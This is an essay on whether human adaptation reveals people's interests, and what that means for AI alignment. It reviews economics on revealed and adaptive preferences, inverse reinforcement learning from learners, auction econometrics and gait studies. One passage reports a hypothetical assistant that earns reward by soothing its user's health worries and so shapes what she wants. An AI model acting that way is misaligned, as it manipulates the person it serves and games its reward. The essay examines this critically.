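# Does human adaptation move toward what people want?

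## What it means for adaptation to move toward what people want

Adaptation is change in a person's behaviour over time in response to experience. For example, people simplify a recipe after cooking it a few times, stop calling a friend who never calls back, or gradually start going to bed later. How far such changes serve the people who make them is an old question in economics and philosophy. It now also matters for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in accordance with what people want or value. Alignment researchers need evidence of what people want or value, and they can get it by asking people or looking at what they choose. They could also watch how behaviour changes. If people tend to move toward what is good for them, an AI system could infer from the direction of those changes what to help them move toward, without having to ask them.

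A system that learns from how people change may end up pursuing whatever those changes move toward. If people drift toward whatever feels good within the next minute, the system will help them get there faster. Some models assume that people adapt toward what they want. For example, *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) simulates people with personal AI assistants, and in its equations individual learning always pulls a person's values toward those that would yield the most utility in current conditions. That may be a fair simplification for studying how assistants can lock values in place, but whether real people learn that way is an empirical question.

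### What people say, choose and change

A stated preference is what a person says they want. A revealed preference is what their choices at one time imply they want, if they choose what they prefer. The idea of revealed preference comes from economics. *How are Preferences Revealed?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2008) defines revealed preferences as the tastes that would explain a person's observed actions, and uses a separate term, "normative preferences", for the person's actual interests. Machine learning has borrowed the economists' approach. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of methods that assume people act to roughly maximise some reward, and infer that reward from their actions. Revealed adaptation is the direction in which a person's behaviour changes over time, read as evidence of what they want. A few algorithms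 already try to infer goals from how a person learns.

Suppose a woman tells her sister that she would like to read novels in bed instead of scrolling on her phone. That is her stated preference. One night, with a book and the phone both on her bedside table, she picks up the phone, so her revealed preference that night is for the phone. Over two months her phone time falls from an hour a night to twenty minutes, which is adaptation. An observer who takes the fall as a sign that she wants less of the phone is relying on revealed adaptation. But she may have reached for the phone first every night, in which case her choices suggest that she prefers the phone, even though the fall in her phone time suggests that she wants less of it.

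Here the change happens to agree with what she told her sister, but it could as easily have been a rise to two hours a night. The fall may have happened because she noticed that she sleeps better, or because the battery is dying. So although her preference is called "revealed", it is inferred from what she did.

Choices at a single moment have a further weakness, because the preference they reveal can depend on when the person is asked to choose. In an example from Beshears and colleagues, an investment takes 4 units of utility and returns 6 one period later, and the person gives half weight to anything that happens later than now. A month ahead, the loss and the gain both get half weight, so the sum is −2 + 3 = 1 and the person plans to invest. On the day itself, the loss counts in full, so the sum is −4 + 3 = −1 and the person backs out. A record of behaviour over time covers more than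 one moment and might be better evidence of what the person wants, though it might also just show the person backing out repeatedly.

### A test for whether a change helps

Suppose a list of numbers, x, describes a person's behaviour, and a function U(x) measures the person's interests, meaning what would make things go better for them. The gradient of U, written ∇U, lists how fast U rises as each number in x rises. As an arrow, it points in the direction of fastest improvement. Let d be the change in behaviour. For a small change,

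U(x + d) − U(x) ≈ ∇U(x) · d

The dot stands for the inner product, which you get by multiplying the matching entries of the two lists and adding up the results. To first order, the change helps when the inner product of d with the gradient is positive, which means that d lies less than ninety degrees from the direction of fastest improvement. A small change in a random direction meets this lenient standard half the time, because for every direction that passes, the opposite one fails. Adaptation has to meet it more than half the time before its direction is evidence about a person's interests.

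Now let the gradient be (1, −3). The first number in x is the woman's hours of late-night entertainment, each of which adds 1 immediately. The second is her hours awake past midnight, each of which subtracts 3 through tiredness the next day. She adds one hour of each, so d = (1, 1), and the inner product is 1 × 1 + (−3) × 1 = −2. She is worse off by 2 overall, but someone who scored only the evening would count the change as a success.

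People learn from a learning signal, which is the error, reward or cost that the learning process responds to, whether or not it matches their interests. Suppose her signal gives the next day's tiredness a quarter of its true weight. The signal's gradient is then (1, −0.75), and the same change scores +0.25. She would make the change because it registers to her as a small improvement.

If she could adjust the two numbers separately, however, this distorted signal would still serve her quite well. Following it exactly would mean d = (1, −0.75), more entertainment and earlier nights, and the true inner product would be 1 + 2.25 = 3.25. The signal gives lost sleep too little weight but still counts it as a harm. In this example the trouble starts because she can't have the entertainment without losing sleep, so what her surroundings allow her to vary matters as well as how she weighs it.

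The test is reliable only for small steps. If U = −x² and x = 1, the gradient is −2, so a change of −3 passes with an inner product of 6. But that change moves the person past the peak at zero to x = −2, where U has dropped from −1 to −4. The test also doesn't help with someone who has stopped changing, who may have found the best option or may no longer be getting any signal to learn from.

### Three claims of rising strength

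The weakest claim is that small changes usually help, meaning that the inner product is positive well over half the time across many people and occasions. This could be true even if people end up far short of what they most want, just as a hiker in fog who only steps uphill may end up on top of a mound far below the summit.

A more ambitious claim is that behaviour ends near the best available point. Beshears and colleagues defend a version of this claim, which they call asymptotic choice. They argue that in most stable environments, early choices serve a person's interests less well than choices made after long experience, so economists should give the experienced choices more weight. They cite the economist Charles Plott, who in 1996 described three stages: choices are at first noisy and prone to error, then systematic, and only later stable and strategically sound. The argument depends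 heavily on the environment being stable and on experience bringing feedback. A child who bites into hot food learns the result at once, while a worker saving for retirement learns it decades later, when it is too late to try again. Even where behaviour does reach the best point, it may take detours, and someone who observes it partway could misjudge its direction.

The boldest claim is that behaviour ends near the best point even when someone else shapes the surroundings. Beshears and colleagues give reason to doubt this, because third-party marketing is one of five conditions they say make people's choices diverge from their interests. (The others are passive acceptance of defaults, complexity, limited personal experience and choices spread over time.) Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, imagine Alice, who asks her AI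 assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. The assistant was trained with rewards for her future satisfaction, and soothing her worries about her health earned more reward than encouraging good habits. So it soothes her, and she keeps eating badly and is truly satisfied. An observer who looked only at her satisfaction would see nothing wrong. According to *Constructive Alignment* (2026), judging AI systems by whether they satisfy expressed preferences has this problem in general, because the standard doesn't distinguish a system that respects people's agency from one that shapes what they come to want.

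Whoever controls a person's surroundings also controls which options are available. The person could take the best available option at every step and still end up worse off than they began, if somebody keeps removing the better ones.

### Three ways to measure a person's interests

The test assumes that someone can write down U. Inferring U from people's choices would make the test circular, because if a person's interests are whatever their behaviour implies, every adaptation passes. In *The Standard of Living*, the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen (1985) objects that equating wellbeing with choice "confounds choosing with benefiting" through something close to a trick of definition. People also choose things for the sake of national pride, a football team or a great-aunt, and their own wellbeing is then secondary. So U has to come from something other than choices, and there are three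 main candidates.

One indication of what a person wants is their stated goal. Stated goals are easy to collect, and a researcher can ask about them at any time. Beshears and colleagues note that you can ask a diner four hours before dinner how many courses she plans to eat, but you can't observe her choice until she is in the restaurant. However, people can also state a goal easily without acting on it. In a survey at one company, two-thirds of respondents said that they were saving too little. A third of those planned to raise their contributions within two months, and almost none did. Economists have traditionally disregarded such statements. Beshears and colleagues think that goes too far, and it would indeed be strange to work out what someone wants without consulting them at all. But stated goals can be badly incomplete. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, the philosopher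 Iason Gabriel (2020) recalls King Midas, whose wish for everything he touched to turn to gold was granted literally.

Another candidate is payoff or wellbeing. Payoff means whatever is counted in a task or a market, such as points, money or minutes. It is precise but misses anything that nobody counted. Sen compares two poor people, one of whom has more money and eats more but is still more undernourished, because he has a faster metabolism and a parasitic disease.

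Reported happiness comes closer to measuring how a person's life is going, and Sen shows that it can diverge from choice even when tastes stay the same. In a version of his case with illustrative numbers, one basket of goods gives a person 6 units of enjoyment in the first year, and a second basket would give 8. The next year, the person enjoys everything less, and the baskets give 3 and 5. The person has the first basket in the first year and the second basket in the next. They prefer the second basket in both years, so they have moved to a basket they rank higher, but their enjoyment has fallen from 6 to 5.

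Happiness is also an incomplete measure of wellbeing, because people can be content with very little. Many accounts therefore add goods that an outsider can check, and Gabriel's list includes health, nutrition, shelter, education and social relationships. Someone then has to decide which goods to include.

The remaining candidate is informed judgment, meaning what the person would want if they knew the relevant facts and reasoned well. This standard would catch many plain mistakes. In surveys, workers on average rate their own employer's stock as less risky than a diversified fund, and presumably few would still think so after a good explanation. But nobody observes informed judgment directly. A researcher has to correct what people say or do, and the correction can reflect the researcher's own views. Beshears and colleagues warn that some "education" amounts to marketing or brainwashing.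 Gabriel, following David Hume, adds that full information and sound reasoning are compatible with any aim, including self-destructive ones.

When measures of what people want agree, the choice among them hardly matters. Beshears and colleagues want governments to advise people only when the measures tend to agree. That rule also seems sensible for anyone who judges other people's adaptation.

### When wants shift to fit circumstances

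Agreement can mislead too, because wants adapt. The standard account is *Sour Grapes*, by the social theorist Jon Elster (1983). A hungry fox who cannot reach some grapes decides that they are sour. Elster calls this adaptive preference formation, meaning that the fox's wants have adjusted to what he can get. In the book's title chapter, *Sour grapes* (reissued in 2016), Elster uses the fox to argue against utilitarianism, the view that societies should maximise the satisfaction of wants or happiness. A utilitarian would see no loss in keeping the grapes from the fox, since the fox thinks they are sour, even though he thinks so only because he cannot have them.

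If someone wants 10 of something and has 4, the gap of 6 closes if they come to have 10, but also if they come to want only 4. Behaviour and wants agree in both cases, so a measure based on that agreement gives both the same perfect score. In a preface to Elster's book, the philosopher Richard Holton argues that if wants adapted without limit, anything we did would satisfy them, and the aim of satisfying wants could no longer guide any decision. He also reports Elster's simpler objection that the fox would have been better off with the grapes.

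Sen applies the same thought to poverty and inequality. He writes that the underdog comes to terms with an unequal society "by bringing desires in line with feasibilities". People without hope may lack the courage to want what others want easily, and their modest desires do not show what they would value on "serious and fearless reflection". Sen (1987), in *Gender and Cooperative Conflicts*, discusses the claim that a typical rural Indian woman would not understand a question about her personal welfare, or would answer it for her whole family. Some scholars concluded that the notion of personal welfare does not apply in such a society. Sen disagrees, because people can be ill or undernourished without noticing it. He calculates that with the same number of men and Africa's ratio of women to men, India would have had about 30 million more women in the 1980s. A satisfaction survey could miss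 deprivation on that scale.

Gabriel applies Sen's argument to AI. People who have had few opportunities may want less because they mistakenly believe that this is all they can hope for. An AI system that serves their revealed preferences would act on "heavily compromised" data and help entrench the discrimination behind it. Observing how preferences change does not obviously solve this problem. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that new preferences are in some sense better informed than the old ones when people learn or reason, but not when people merely adapt to an oppressive or addictive environment.

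But not every such change is damage. A pianist who permanently injures a hand and comes to love teaching has fitted her wants to her options, and it is hard to see what she would gain by longing to perform. Elster allows for this. He sees Stoics and Buddhists who deliberately train themselves to want what the world offers as planning their own characters, whereas the fox's wants change "behind his back". The final wants may be identical, but they come about differently.

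Perhaps, then, an adapted want is acceptable if the person endorses it on reflection. This test works well for the pianist, but less well for Alice, who by the end endorses what her assistant has done to her, or for Sen's cases, where long habit has shaped the reflection too. Requiring full information about every alternative would be too strict, since nobody has that about their own life. It is more workable to look at the conditions under which someone changed. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) lists several that matter, including whether people have meaningful options, understand the consequences, can refuse or leave, and can still revise their goals.

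Behaviour alone reveals little of this. Two employees might both have stopped applying for promotion and say that they are happy where they are. One discovered that she would rather have her evenings free, while the other was rejected five times and concluded that promotion was unattainable. Their application records would show the same decline. To tell them apart, an observer would have to find out about the rejections, or offer both a promotion and see who accepts.

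## Inferring a person's goals from the way they learn

In reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward function, which is a rule that scores outcomes, and a machine learns by trial and error to earn a high score. In inverse reinforcement learning, an observer records what an expert does in each situation and looks for a reward function under which that behaviour would be the best available. Engineers have used it for self-driving vehicles, by inferring what human drivers try to avoid and having the vehicle avoid the same things on unfamiliar roads. But many reward functions fit the same behaviour. One that scores everything at zero fits any behaviour, because no other behaviour could score higher. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that an observer can know enough to imitate an expert without knowing how much weight the expert gives to each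 thing they care about.

### Watching someone improve

Experts also show only a small part of what they know. A racing driver who has mastered a circuit takes the same line every lap, so an observer never finds out how bad the gravel is. A driver who is still learning runs onto the gravel, loses time, and brakes earlier on the next lap. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli, 2020) uses the example of a driver on a new circuit and makes the point that a learner's mistakes show which situations to avoid as well as which to seek.

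Jacq, Geist and colleagues introduced the problem in *Learning from a Learner* (2019). They imagine a man watching a friend learn a board game by playing against her grandfather. The man doesn't speak their language, so they can't explain the rules to him. The grandfather isn't very good, and the friend needs only a few games to beat him. Jacq and colleagues think the man could work out the aim of the game and outplay them both, provided that each of the friend's strategies is better than the one before. The aim must then be one that makes each strategy an improvement on the last.

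Turning this into an algorithm requires a model of how the learner improves. The learner has a policy, which gives the probability of each action in each situation. At every step, the learner works out how much reward each action would bring if it followed its current policy afterwards, then shifts toward the better actions while keeping some randomness. In suitable units, the new probability of an action is proportional to e^Q, where Q is that reward. So if a learner now takes the left path 73 per cent of the time and the right path 27 per cent, the left path must be worth about 1 more, since the natural logarithm of 73/27 is about 1. The observer also needs the earlier policy, because the value of each path depends on what the learner would do next. Two successive policies are then enough to recover the reward function, apart from adjustments that leave the best behaviour unchanged.

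In a small grid world, a learner who moved at random scored −19.7, and a single improvement raised the score to 0.72. The observer, who knew both policies exactly, recovered a reward function from them, and an agent trained on it scored 5.68, the maximum. When the observer instead saw only 1,000 actions after each update, it still outscored three of four kinds of learner and fell slightly short of the fourth (3.65 against 3.99).

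Jacq and colleagues also tried four simulated robots. With three of them, the observer exceeded the learner's last recorded performance by 40 to 54 per cent of the learner's total recorded improvement. Jacq and colleagues had stopped the learners early, which left room for the observer to do better. With the fourth, a one-legged hopper, the observer did much worse than the learner's first recorded performance. The hopper often fell over early in training, and Jacq and colleagues suspect that the algorithm inferred that lying on the ground was rewarding. People also spend a lot of time in states they would rather not be in.

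### Reading the goal off each update

Steady improvement is a strong assumption to make about people. Someone who changes their tennis grip, for example, usually plays worse for a while. Ramponi and colleagues instead assume, in their algorithm LOGEL, that each change in the learner's policy equals a learning rate times the gradient of expected reward. Such a step can overshoot, so performance can get worse. They cite some evidence that human learning works similarly.

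LOGEL treats the reward as a weighted sum of features, such as speed and distance from the barrier, and the observer has to find the list of weights, w. Let Δₜ be the change at step t in the learner's policy parameters, which are the adjustable numbers behind the policy, such as how early to brake. Let αₜ be the learning rate, and let Gₜ be a table of how fast each feature rises as each parameter rises. If the learner follows the gradient, the change should be αₜGₜw. LOGEL picks the weights for which this prediction misses by the least:

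minimise over w: Σₜ ‖Δₜ − αₜGₜw‖²

The double bars with the square mean the sum of the squared errors. This is a least-squares problem, like fitting a straight line through scattered points, so one formula gives the answer:

ŵ = (Σₜ αₜ² GₜᵀGₜ)⁻¹ (Σₜ αₜ GₜᵀΔₜ)

Gᵀ is G with its rows and columns swapped. The formula needs the inverse to exist, and it doesn't if, for example, two features always rise and fall together. Then the updates can't show which of the two the learner is responding to.

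An observer of real behaviour sees actions but not parameters or learning rates. LOGEL therefore estimates the parameters from the recorded actions, then alternates between estimating the learning rates and estimating the weights until both settle. Because doubling every learning rate and halving every weight predicts the same changes, an observer who doesn't know the rates can learn only the proportions between the weights.

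Ramponi and colleagues tested LOGEL on a grid with five kinds of area, which the learner's reward function weighted at −3, −1, −5, 7 and 0. The observer recovered the weights from a single update when its estimate of the gradient was accurate, but needed several when the estimate was noisy. It also succeeded with learners that used other learning rules, which is encouraging because nobody knows exactly which rule a person follows. On simulated robots, LOGEL found a usable reward function for the hopper, where the earlier algorithm had failed. It also found one for a reaching arm, though the arm learned more slowly with it. In both cases the researchers chose the features by hand and skipped the first updates, which were too noisy.

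Sivakumar, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents*, focus on learners whose parameters are hidden. They pool recordings from neighbouring moments in the learning process because the policy hardly changes between them. A larger pool contains more data but mixes more policies, so an intermediate size works best. They represent the reward function with a neural network, so they don't need to choose features by hand. But they have to assume that the learning rate is small and that the observer knows it, and the second assumption is demanding when the learner is a person.

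### A perfect fit to the wrong goal

In all these simulations, the reward function that drove the learner was also the standard for judging the observer. A simulated learner has no interests apart from its reward function, so the tests could not show what happens when a learner's interests differ from the signal it learns from.

Suppose a man is teaching himself to cook. He cares equally about how his dinners taste and how healthy they are, so his interests weight taste and health at (1, 1). He notices the taste at once, but the effects on his health take years to appear, so his learning responds only to taste, with weights of (1, 0). He can vary the amounts of butter and vegetables. Each extra unit of butter adds 1 to taste and takes 2 from health, and each extra unit of vegetables adds 1 to health without changing the taste.

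With a learning rate of 0.1, he adds 0.1 units of butter every week and leaves the vegetables alone. LOGEL has to find weights for taste (w₁) and health (w₂) that explain both:

Butter: 0.1 × (w₁ − 2w₂) = 0.1

Vegetables: 0.1 × w₂ = 0

The only solution is (1, 0), and it predicts every week's change without error. Yet after ten weeks his dinners have gained 1 in taste and lost 2 in health, so by his own standard he is 1 worse off. If he had learned from both features, he would have cut the butter by 0.1 and added 0.1 of vegetables each week, and been 2 better off after ten weeks.

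Watching him for another year would not help, because the new updates would fit just as well. LOGEL has correctly found what drives his learning. The mistake would be to then read (1, 0) as what he wants and build a recipe assistant that adds the butter faster. A bad fit would be a sign that the model of learning is wrong, but a good fit doesn't show that the recovered goal is the person's interest. The observer has to learn that another way, such as by asking him or measuring his health.

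This problem remains even for a method that assumes nothing about how people learn. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) can infer goals from behaviour that is arbitrarily far from optimal, but it needs training examples of behaviour already labelled with the correct goals. If the labels record what people would endorse on reflection, the method might learn that rising butter use doesn't always mean indifference to health. It would repeat the mistake if the labels came from what people chose.

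### Working out what a click is worth

Economists face a similar problem in search advertising, where search engines auction the ad positions next to their results. Each advertiser has a private value for a click, and the search engine sees the bids but not the values. Economists usually infer the values by assuming an equilibrium, in which everyone's bid is already the best response to everyone else's. Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015), in *Econometrics for Learning Agents*, doubt this assumption because the market changes constantly and advertisers are still learning how to bid. They assume only that bidders have low regret. Regret is the gap between what a bidder earned and what they would have earned from the best single bid, chosen in hindsight and kept throughout, with everyone else bidding as they did. Bidders in equilibrium have no regret, but a bidder who keeps changing bids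 can also have low regret.

Suppose an advertiser received 10 clicks for 20 dollars. A higher fixed bid would have brought 14 clicks for 40 dollars, and a lower one 6 clicks for 8 dollars. If the advertiser has no regret, the 4 extra clicks were not worth another 20 dollars, so a click is worth at most 5 dollars. Saving 12 dollars was not worth losing 4 clicks either, so a click is worth at least 3 dollars. If the observer allows a regret of 4 dollars, the range widens to between 2 and 6 dollars. Nekipelov and colleagues call the set of all pairs of value and regret consistent with the data the rationalizable set. To get a single estimate, they choose the value that implies the smallest regret as a share of what the best fixed bid would have earned.

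They applied this to a week of data from nine accounts on Microsoft's Bing search engine. All nine were in the same industry and changed their bids often, up to several times an hour. For almost 30 per cent of the listings in an account, the researchers could find a value that explained the bids with practically no regret. For the rest, the smallest relative regret was spread fairly evenly between zero and 40 per cent, which they take as a sign that the advertisers were still learning. Bids averaged about 60 per cent of the estimated value. Nobody outside the firms knew the true values, so the researchers couldn't check their estimates. Advertisers who change bids that often probably use software, so the data may reveal more about bidding programs than about people.

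Nisan and Noti (2016), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics*, could check such inferences because they had assigned the players' values. They put 120 people into groups of five, and each group bid in 1,500 simulated auctions over 25 minutes. A click was worth 21, 27, 33, 39 or 45 coins, depending on the player. Half of the groups used a payment rule under which bidding one's true value is always best. The other half used a rule common among search engines, under which bidding one's true value isn't always best. Some players knew their value, and others had to deduce it from their earnings.

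On average, the players adapted toward higher payoffs. For each of the five values, their regret was significantly lower in the last third of the game than in the first. But they also changed their bids more and more often as the game went on.

The inferred values were only moderately accurate. Under the rule that rewards honest bidding, the typical error was 23.4 per cent, no better than averaging each player's bids. Under the commercial rule, it was 25.5 per cent, compared with 28.9 and 30.6 per cent for two methods that assume equilibrium. Only the difference from the 30.6 per cent method was statistically significant.

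These averages combine very different results for players with high and low click values. In the second half of the game, people whose clicks were worth 45 coins earned within 6 per cent of what the best fixed bid would have earned them, while people whose clicks were worth 21 coins earned less than half of what their best fixed bid would have. The method was also less accurate for low values. Under the honest-bidding rule, its error was about 13 per cent for the highest value and 40 per cent for the lowest. Under the commercial rule, it overestimated the lowest value by 37 per cent on average.

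A player with a low value does best by bidding low and accepting a poor position, which feels like losing. Nisan and Noti suggest that these players got frustrated and kept trying to win. Values were assigned at random, so the players' own characteristics can't explain this. If the players learned partly from the feeling of winning, this is an example of the cook's problem in real people. The method couldn't represent a taste for winning, so it inferred a higher value per click. But perhaps the players simply enjoyed winning and wanted more than coins.

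A follow-up paper, *A "Quantal Regret" Method for Structural Econometrics in Repeated Games* (Nisan and Noti, 2017), allows for imperfect players. Its method averages over all possible values, giving exponentially less weight to a value the more regret it implies, instead of choosing the one value with the least regret. In one game with a hidden payoff of 10, the equilibrium method gave 13.7, the least-regret method 13 and the new one about 10.2. Across 108 sessions of two-player games, the typical error (root mean square) fell from 3.25 points with the least-regret method to 2.29 with the new one. In the auctions, it fell from 6.26 to 4.22 coins under the honest-bidding rule and from 8.02 to 5.09 under the commercial one.

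Guessing the middle value, 33 coins, for every player without using the bids would have given a typical error of about 8.5 coins. The least-regret method barely beat that under the commercial rule, and both equilibrium methods did worse. The bids clearly contain some information that the averaging method uses, but an error of 4 or 5 coins is still large when the values are only 6 coins apart. The game was also a simple case, with one unknown number per player and rules that the observer knew completely.

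Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) prove in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* that an observer who knows only that a learner's average regret shrinks toward zero can learn at most which action is best. Guessing that the learner's latest action is the best one works almost as well as the learner's own choices, but no method is guaranteed to recover how much better the best action is. For example, someone who gets 10 units of enjoyment from a thriller and always watches thrillers has no regret whether a comedy would give them 9 units or 0, and their viewing record is the same in both cases.

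A person's goals are easier to infer if the person keeps choosing every option, with probabilities that reflect how good each one seems, and if those impressions become accurate over time. An observer who knows how the probabilities depend on the impressions can then infer the relative value of every option from how often the person picks it. For example, a viewer who still watches a comedy one night in four reveals more about how much they value comedies than one who never does.

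### Helping someone who is still learning their tastes

So far the observer has only watched, but *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies a robot that also acts. In a multi-armed bandit problem, someone repeatedly picks from several options with unknown average rewards, like a gambler choosing among slot machines. In this version, the person suggests an option, the robot decides which option to take, and the person experiences the result. The robot never sees the reward, so it has to infer what the person likes from their suggestions while the person is still finding that out too.

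If people already know their tastes and only slip up at random, the robot can take whichever option the person has suggested most often, and on average it will make only a limited number of mistakes, however long it runs. If the person is still learning their tastes, the same robot can go wrong permanently. Say someone tries a new café once, on a bad day, and goes back to the old one. A robot that orders from the café they have asked for most will keep ordering from the old one, and neither of them will ever discover that the new one is better. In a variant where the robot could either choose for the person or let them choose, the best robots first made the person sample all the options, then let the person choose and watched what they picked, and only then chose for them.

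Chan and colleagues simulated people who chose among four options for 50 rounds, where each choice gave a reward of 1 or 0. One type of simulated person usually chose the option with the best average reward so far. A robot with the right model of this type raised the total reward by 2.13, while a robot that assumed the person already knew their tastes lowered it by 3.95. For three of the four types of imperfect learner, a robot that ignored learning was worse than no robot.

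The easiest type to help was a poor learner that repeats a choice after a success and switches at random after a failure. On its own, this type never settles on the best option, but the robot can infer from each suggestion whether the last attempt succeeded. With the robot's help, it came close to the best result that any of the simulated learners achieved alone. Someone who adapts well may therefore reveal less through their choices than someone who adapts poorly.

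Chan and colleagues treat the rewards a person experiences as that person's true preferences, so their robot would help the cook find more butter. The robot also needs a roughly correct model of how the person learns. When it assumed the wrong learning strategy, it often did harm. But one simple model, in which the person usually picks the option that has been best so far, worked at least somewhat for all four types of imperfect learner. All the people were simulated, and Chan and colleagues call for research into which strategies real people use.

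## Walking: gait shifts toward lower energy use

Walking is a good test of whether people adapt toward something that benefits them. Researchers can measure how much energy a gait (a way of walking) uses without asking the walker or assuming that the walker chose well, so the test isn't circular. For someone who just wants to get to the shops, a gait that uses less energy is an improvement as long as nothing else gets worse, though someone who walks to lose weight might want to use more.

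### Measuring the cost of a gait

A volunteer walks on a treadmill in a mask that measures the oxygen they use and the carbon dioxide they breathe out, which researchers use to calculate how fast the body is using energy. The reading takes minutes to settle, so the volunteer walks for about five minutes at their usual step frequency (steps per minute), then about five minutes at each of several higher and lower frequencies, keeping time with a metronome. Energy use plotted against step frequency forms a bowl-shaped curve. It rises at high frequencies because swinging the legs quickly takes more energy, and at low frequencies because long steps lose more energy each time a foot lands.

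*Behavioural energetics in human locomotion* (McAllister, Chen and Selinger, 2025) reviews nearly a century of research on energy use in human movement. On level ground, people usually choose a speed, step frequency and step width near those that use the least energy for the distance covered. That doesn't show that they adapted toward this gait, because evolution may have shaped human bodies to suit it, or years of practice may have made it efficient. To observe adaptation, researchers have to change which gait uses the least energy and check whether people shift toward it.

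### Moving the cheapest gait

In *Humans Can Continuously Optimize Energetic Cost during Walking*, Selinger, O'Connor and colleagues (2015) used an exoskeleton, a machine worn on the body, to change which gait used the least energy. Motors at the knees resisted leg movement more as step frequency rose, so the most efficient gait had fewer steps per minute than usual. On another day, the researchers reversed the rule so that quicker steps used the least energy. Nine people walked under both rules at a fixed speed, at which they usually took about 108 steps per minute.

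For the first 12 minutes with the resistance on, participants kept to their usual step frequency, although a small change would have saved energy. The researchers then had them spend 15 minutes on exploration, which means trying behaviours other than the current one. Participants took quick steps and slow steps, sometimes following a metronome. When they could choose freely again, they immediately shifted toward the gait that used less energy. With the resistance on quick steps, they settled 5.7 per cent below their usual frequency, at about 102 steps per minute, and used 8.1 per cent less energy than they would have at their usual frequency under the same resistance. With the resistance on slow steps, they settled 6.9 per cent above their usual frequency and saved 4.0 per cent.

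A general drift toward slower or quicker steps can't explain both results. Nor were people simply avoiding the resistance, because the gait that used the least energy wasn't the one with the least resistance. When a metronome held them at a step frequency with very little resistance and then stopped, they moved within seconds to a frequency that had more resistance but used less energy. They had evidently learned which gait used the least energy. When the researchers switched the motors off, people kept their new step frequency for minutes, even though their old one now used less energy again.

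According to McAllister and colleagues, people who adapt like this seem unaware of it and can't describe their new preference. So an observer who counted their steps would learn something the walkers couldn't tell them.

### Who finds the cheaper gait

Selinger, Wong and colleagues (2019), in *How humans initiate energy optimization and converge on their optimal gaits*, repeated the experiment with 36 people to see what starts the process. With the resistance on quick steps, six people adapted without prompting. They settled 8.0 per cent below their usual step frequency and covered about two-thirds of that distance in the first 66 seconds, or 120 steps. Their step frequency had been more variable than other people's before the resistance came on, with a standard deviation of 1.5 per cent compared with 1.1 per cent. People with uneven steps, by accident, try gaits on either side of their usual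 one. But across all 36 people, variability accounted for only 22 per cent of the differences in how far they adapted.

The other 30 people kept their usual gait until the researchers gave them further experience and then let them choose how to walk. After walking with slow, low-energy steps, people moved toward the new lowest-energy gait. After walking with quick, high-energy steps, they went back to their old gait within a few steps. A third group followed a metronome that moved gradually through the whole range of step frequencies and back to their usual one. This took them through the lower-energy gaits, but at first they didn't adapt at all.

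Some people began their free walking at 15 per cent below their usual step frequency, which was lower than the frequency that used the least energy. They sped up over about 20 steps and settled at 6.6 per cent below. If they had been choosing the best gait they had tried so far, they would have stayed at 15 per cent. Instead, they seem to have kept changing their gait for as long as each change reduced their energy use, although this observation comes from only four people.

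Selinger and colleagues also built a model of why most people stay put. A simulated walker predicts the cost of every step frequency and corrects the prediction after each step:

new prediction = old prediction + α × (measured cost − old prediction)

Before the resistance comes on, energy use is 1.00 at the usual frequency and slightly higher at every other frequency. The resistance raises energy use to 1.25 at the usual frequency, but only to 1.18 at a frequency about 8 per cent lower. With a learning rate, α, of 0.5, the walker's prediction for the usual frequency rises from 1.00 to 1.125 after one step. If the walker corrects only that prediction, they still expect energy use of about 1.00 at neighbouring frequencies, so they try those and soon find the gait that uses less energy. The six people who adapted unprompted behaved like this.

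The other 30 behaved more like a walker who adds the same 0.125 to the predicted energy use of every gait, as if walking had become harder in general. The usual gait still looks best to that walker. They start searching for another only when something leads them to a gait that uses 1.18, after they had come to expect every gait to use at least 1.25.

This is a sensible response to a headwind or a heavy rucksack, when a different gait might not help. But these people had never noticed a better gait, and an observer who saw only their steady steps might wrongly conclude that they had found their best one.

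### Step width, uneven steps and variability

Abram, Selinger and Donelan (2019), in *Energy optimization is a major objective in the real-time control*, found much the same with step width. Their treadmill tilted more steeply when people took narrower steps, so wide steps used the least energy. None of the eight people widened their steps unprompted in the first six minutes, or after being made to take narrow steps for five minutes. They began to adapt only after being made to take wide steps for five minutes. Their steps ended up roughly 6 centimetres wider, and they used 14.4 per cent less energy than they would have at their original width on the tilting treadmill. They adapted more slowly than people did with step frequency, taking some 250 seconds to make about two-thirds of the change.

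People stopped slightly short of the step width that used the least energy, though the difference in energy use was too small to detect. Abram and colleagues admit that people may have been seeking the shallowest slope instead of the lowest energy use. They add that no experiment of this kind can exclude every other goal that would lead to the same gait.

In another experiment that McAllister and colleagues describe, the speed of the treadmill depended on how unequal a person's left and right steps were, and an uneven gait used the least energy. People gave up their even steps to save energy. The same researchers then made even steps take less energy for people who walked unevenly after a stroke, and most of them began to walk more evenly. So a designer who controls how much energy each gait takes can move people toward a healthy gait or away from one.

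McAllister and colleagues describe a 2022 study of assistive exoskeletons by Abram, Poggensee and colleagues, in which people's gait became more variable when they first used the device and then steadier with experience. Their energy use fell as their gait became steadier. One interpretation is that people search widely at first and narrow the search as they find better gaits. If so, unusually variable behaviour may mean that someone is still learning, and an observer should be slow to assume that their current behaviour is what they want.

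### Where people miss or refuse the cheapest gait

People did not shift to a lower-energy gait when they walked outdoors, even though slopes and bends made their steps more variable. In *Is natural variability in gait sufficient to initiate spontaneous energy optimization*, Wong, Selinger and Donelan (2019) tested whether this variability would lead people to such a gait without a metronome. Ten people in knee exoskeletons walked 2 kilometres in about 20 minutes on a track and hilly paths. They started at 121.7 steps per minute and finished at 121.9. Their step frequency varied 3.7 times as much as on a treadmill, and on average they took about 450 steps close to the gait that used the least energy, which would have saved them 8 per cent.

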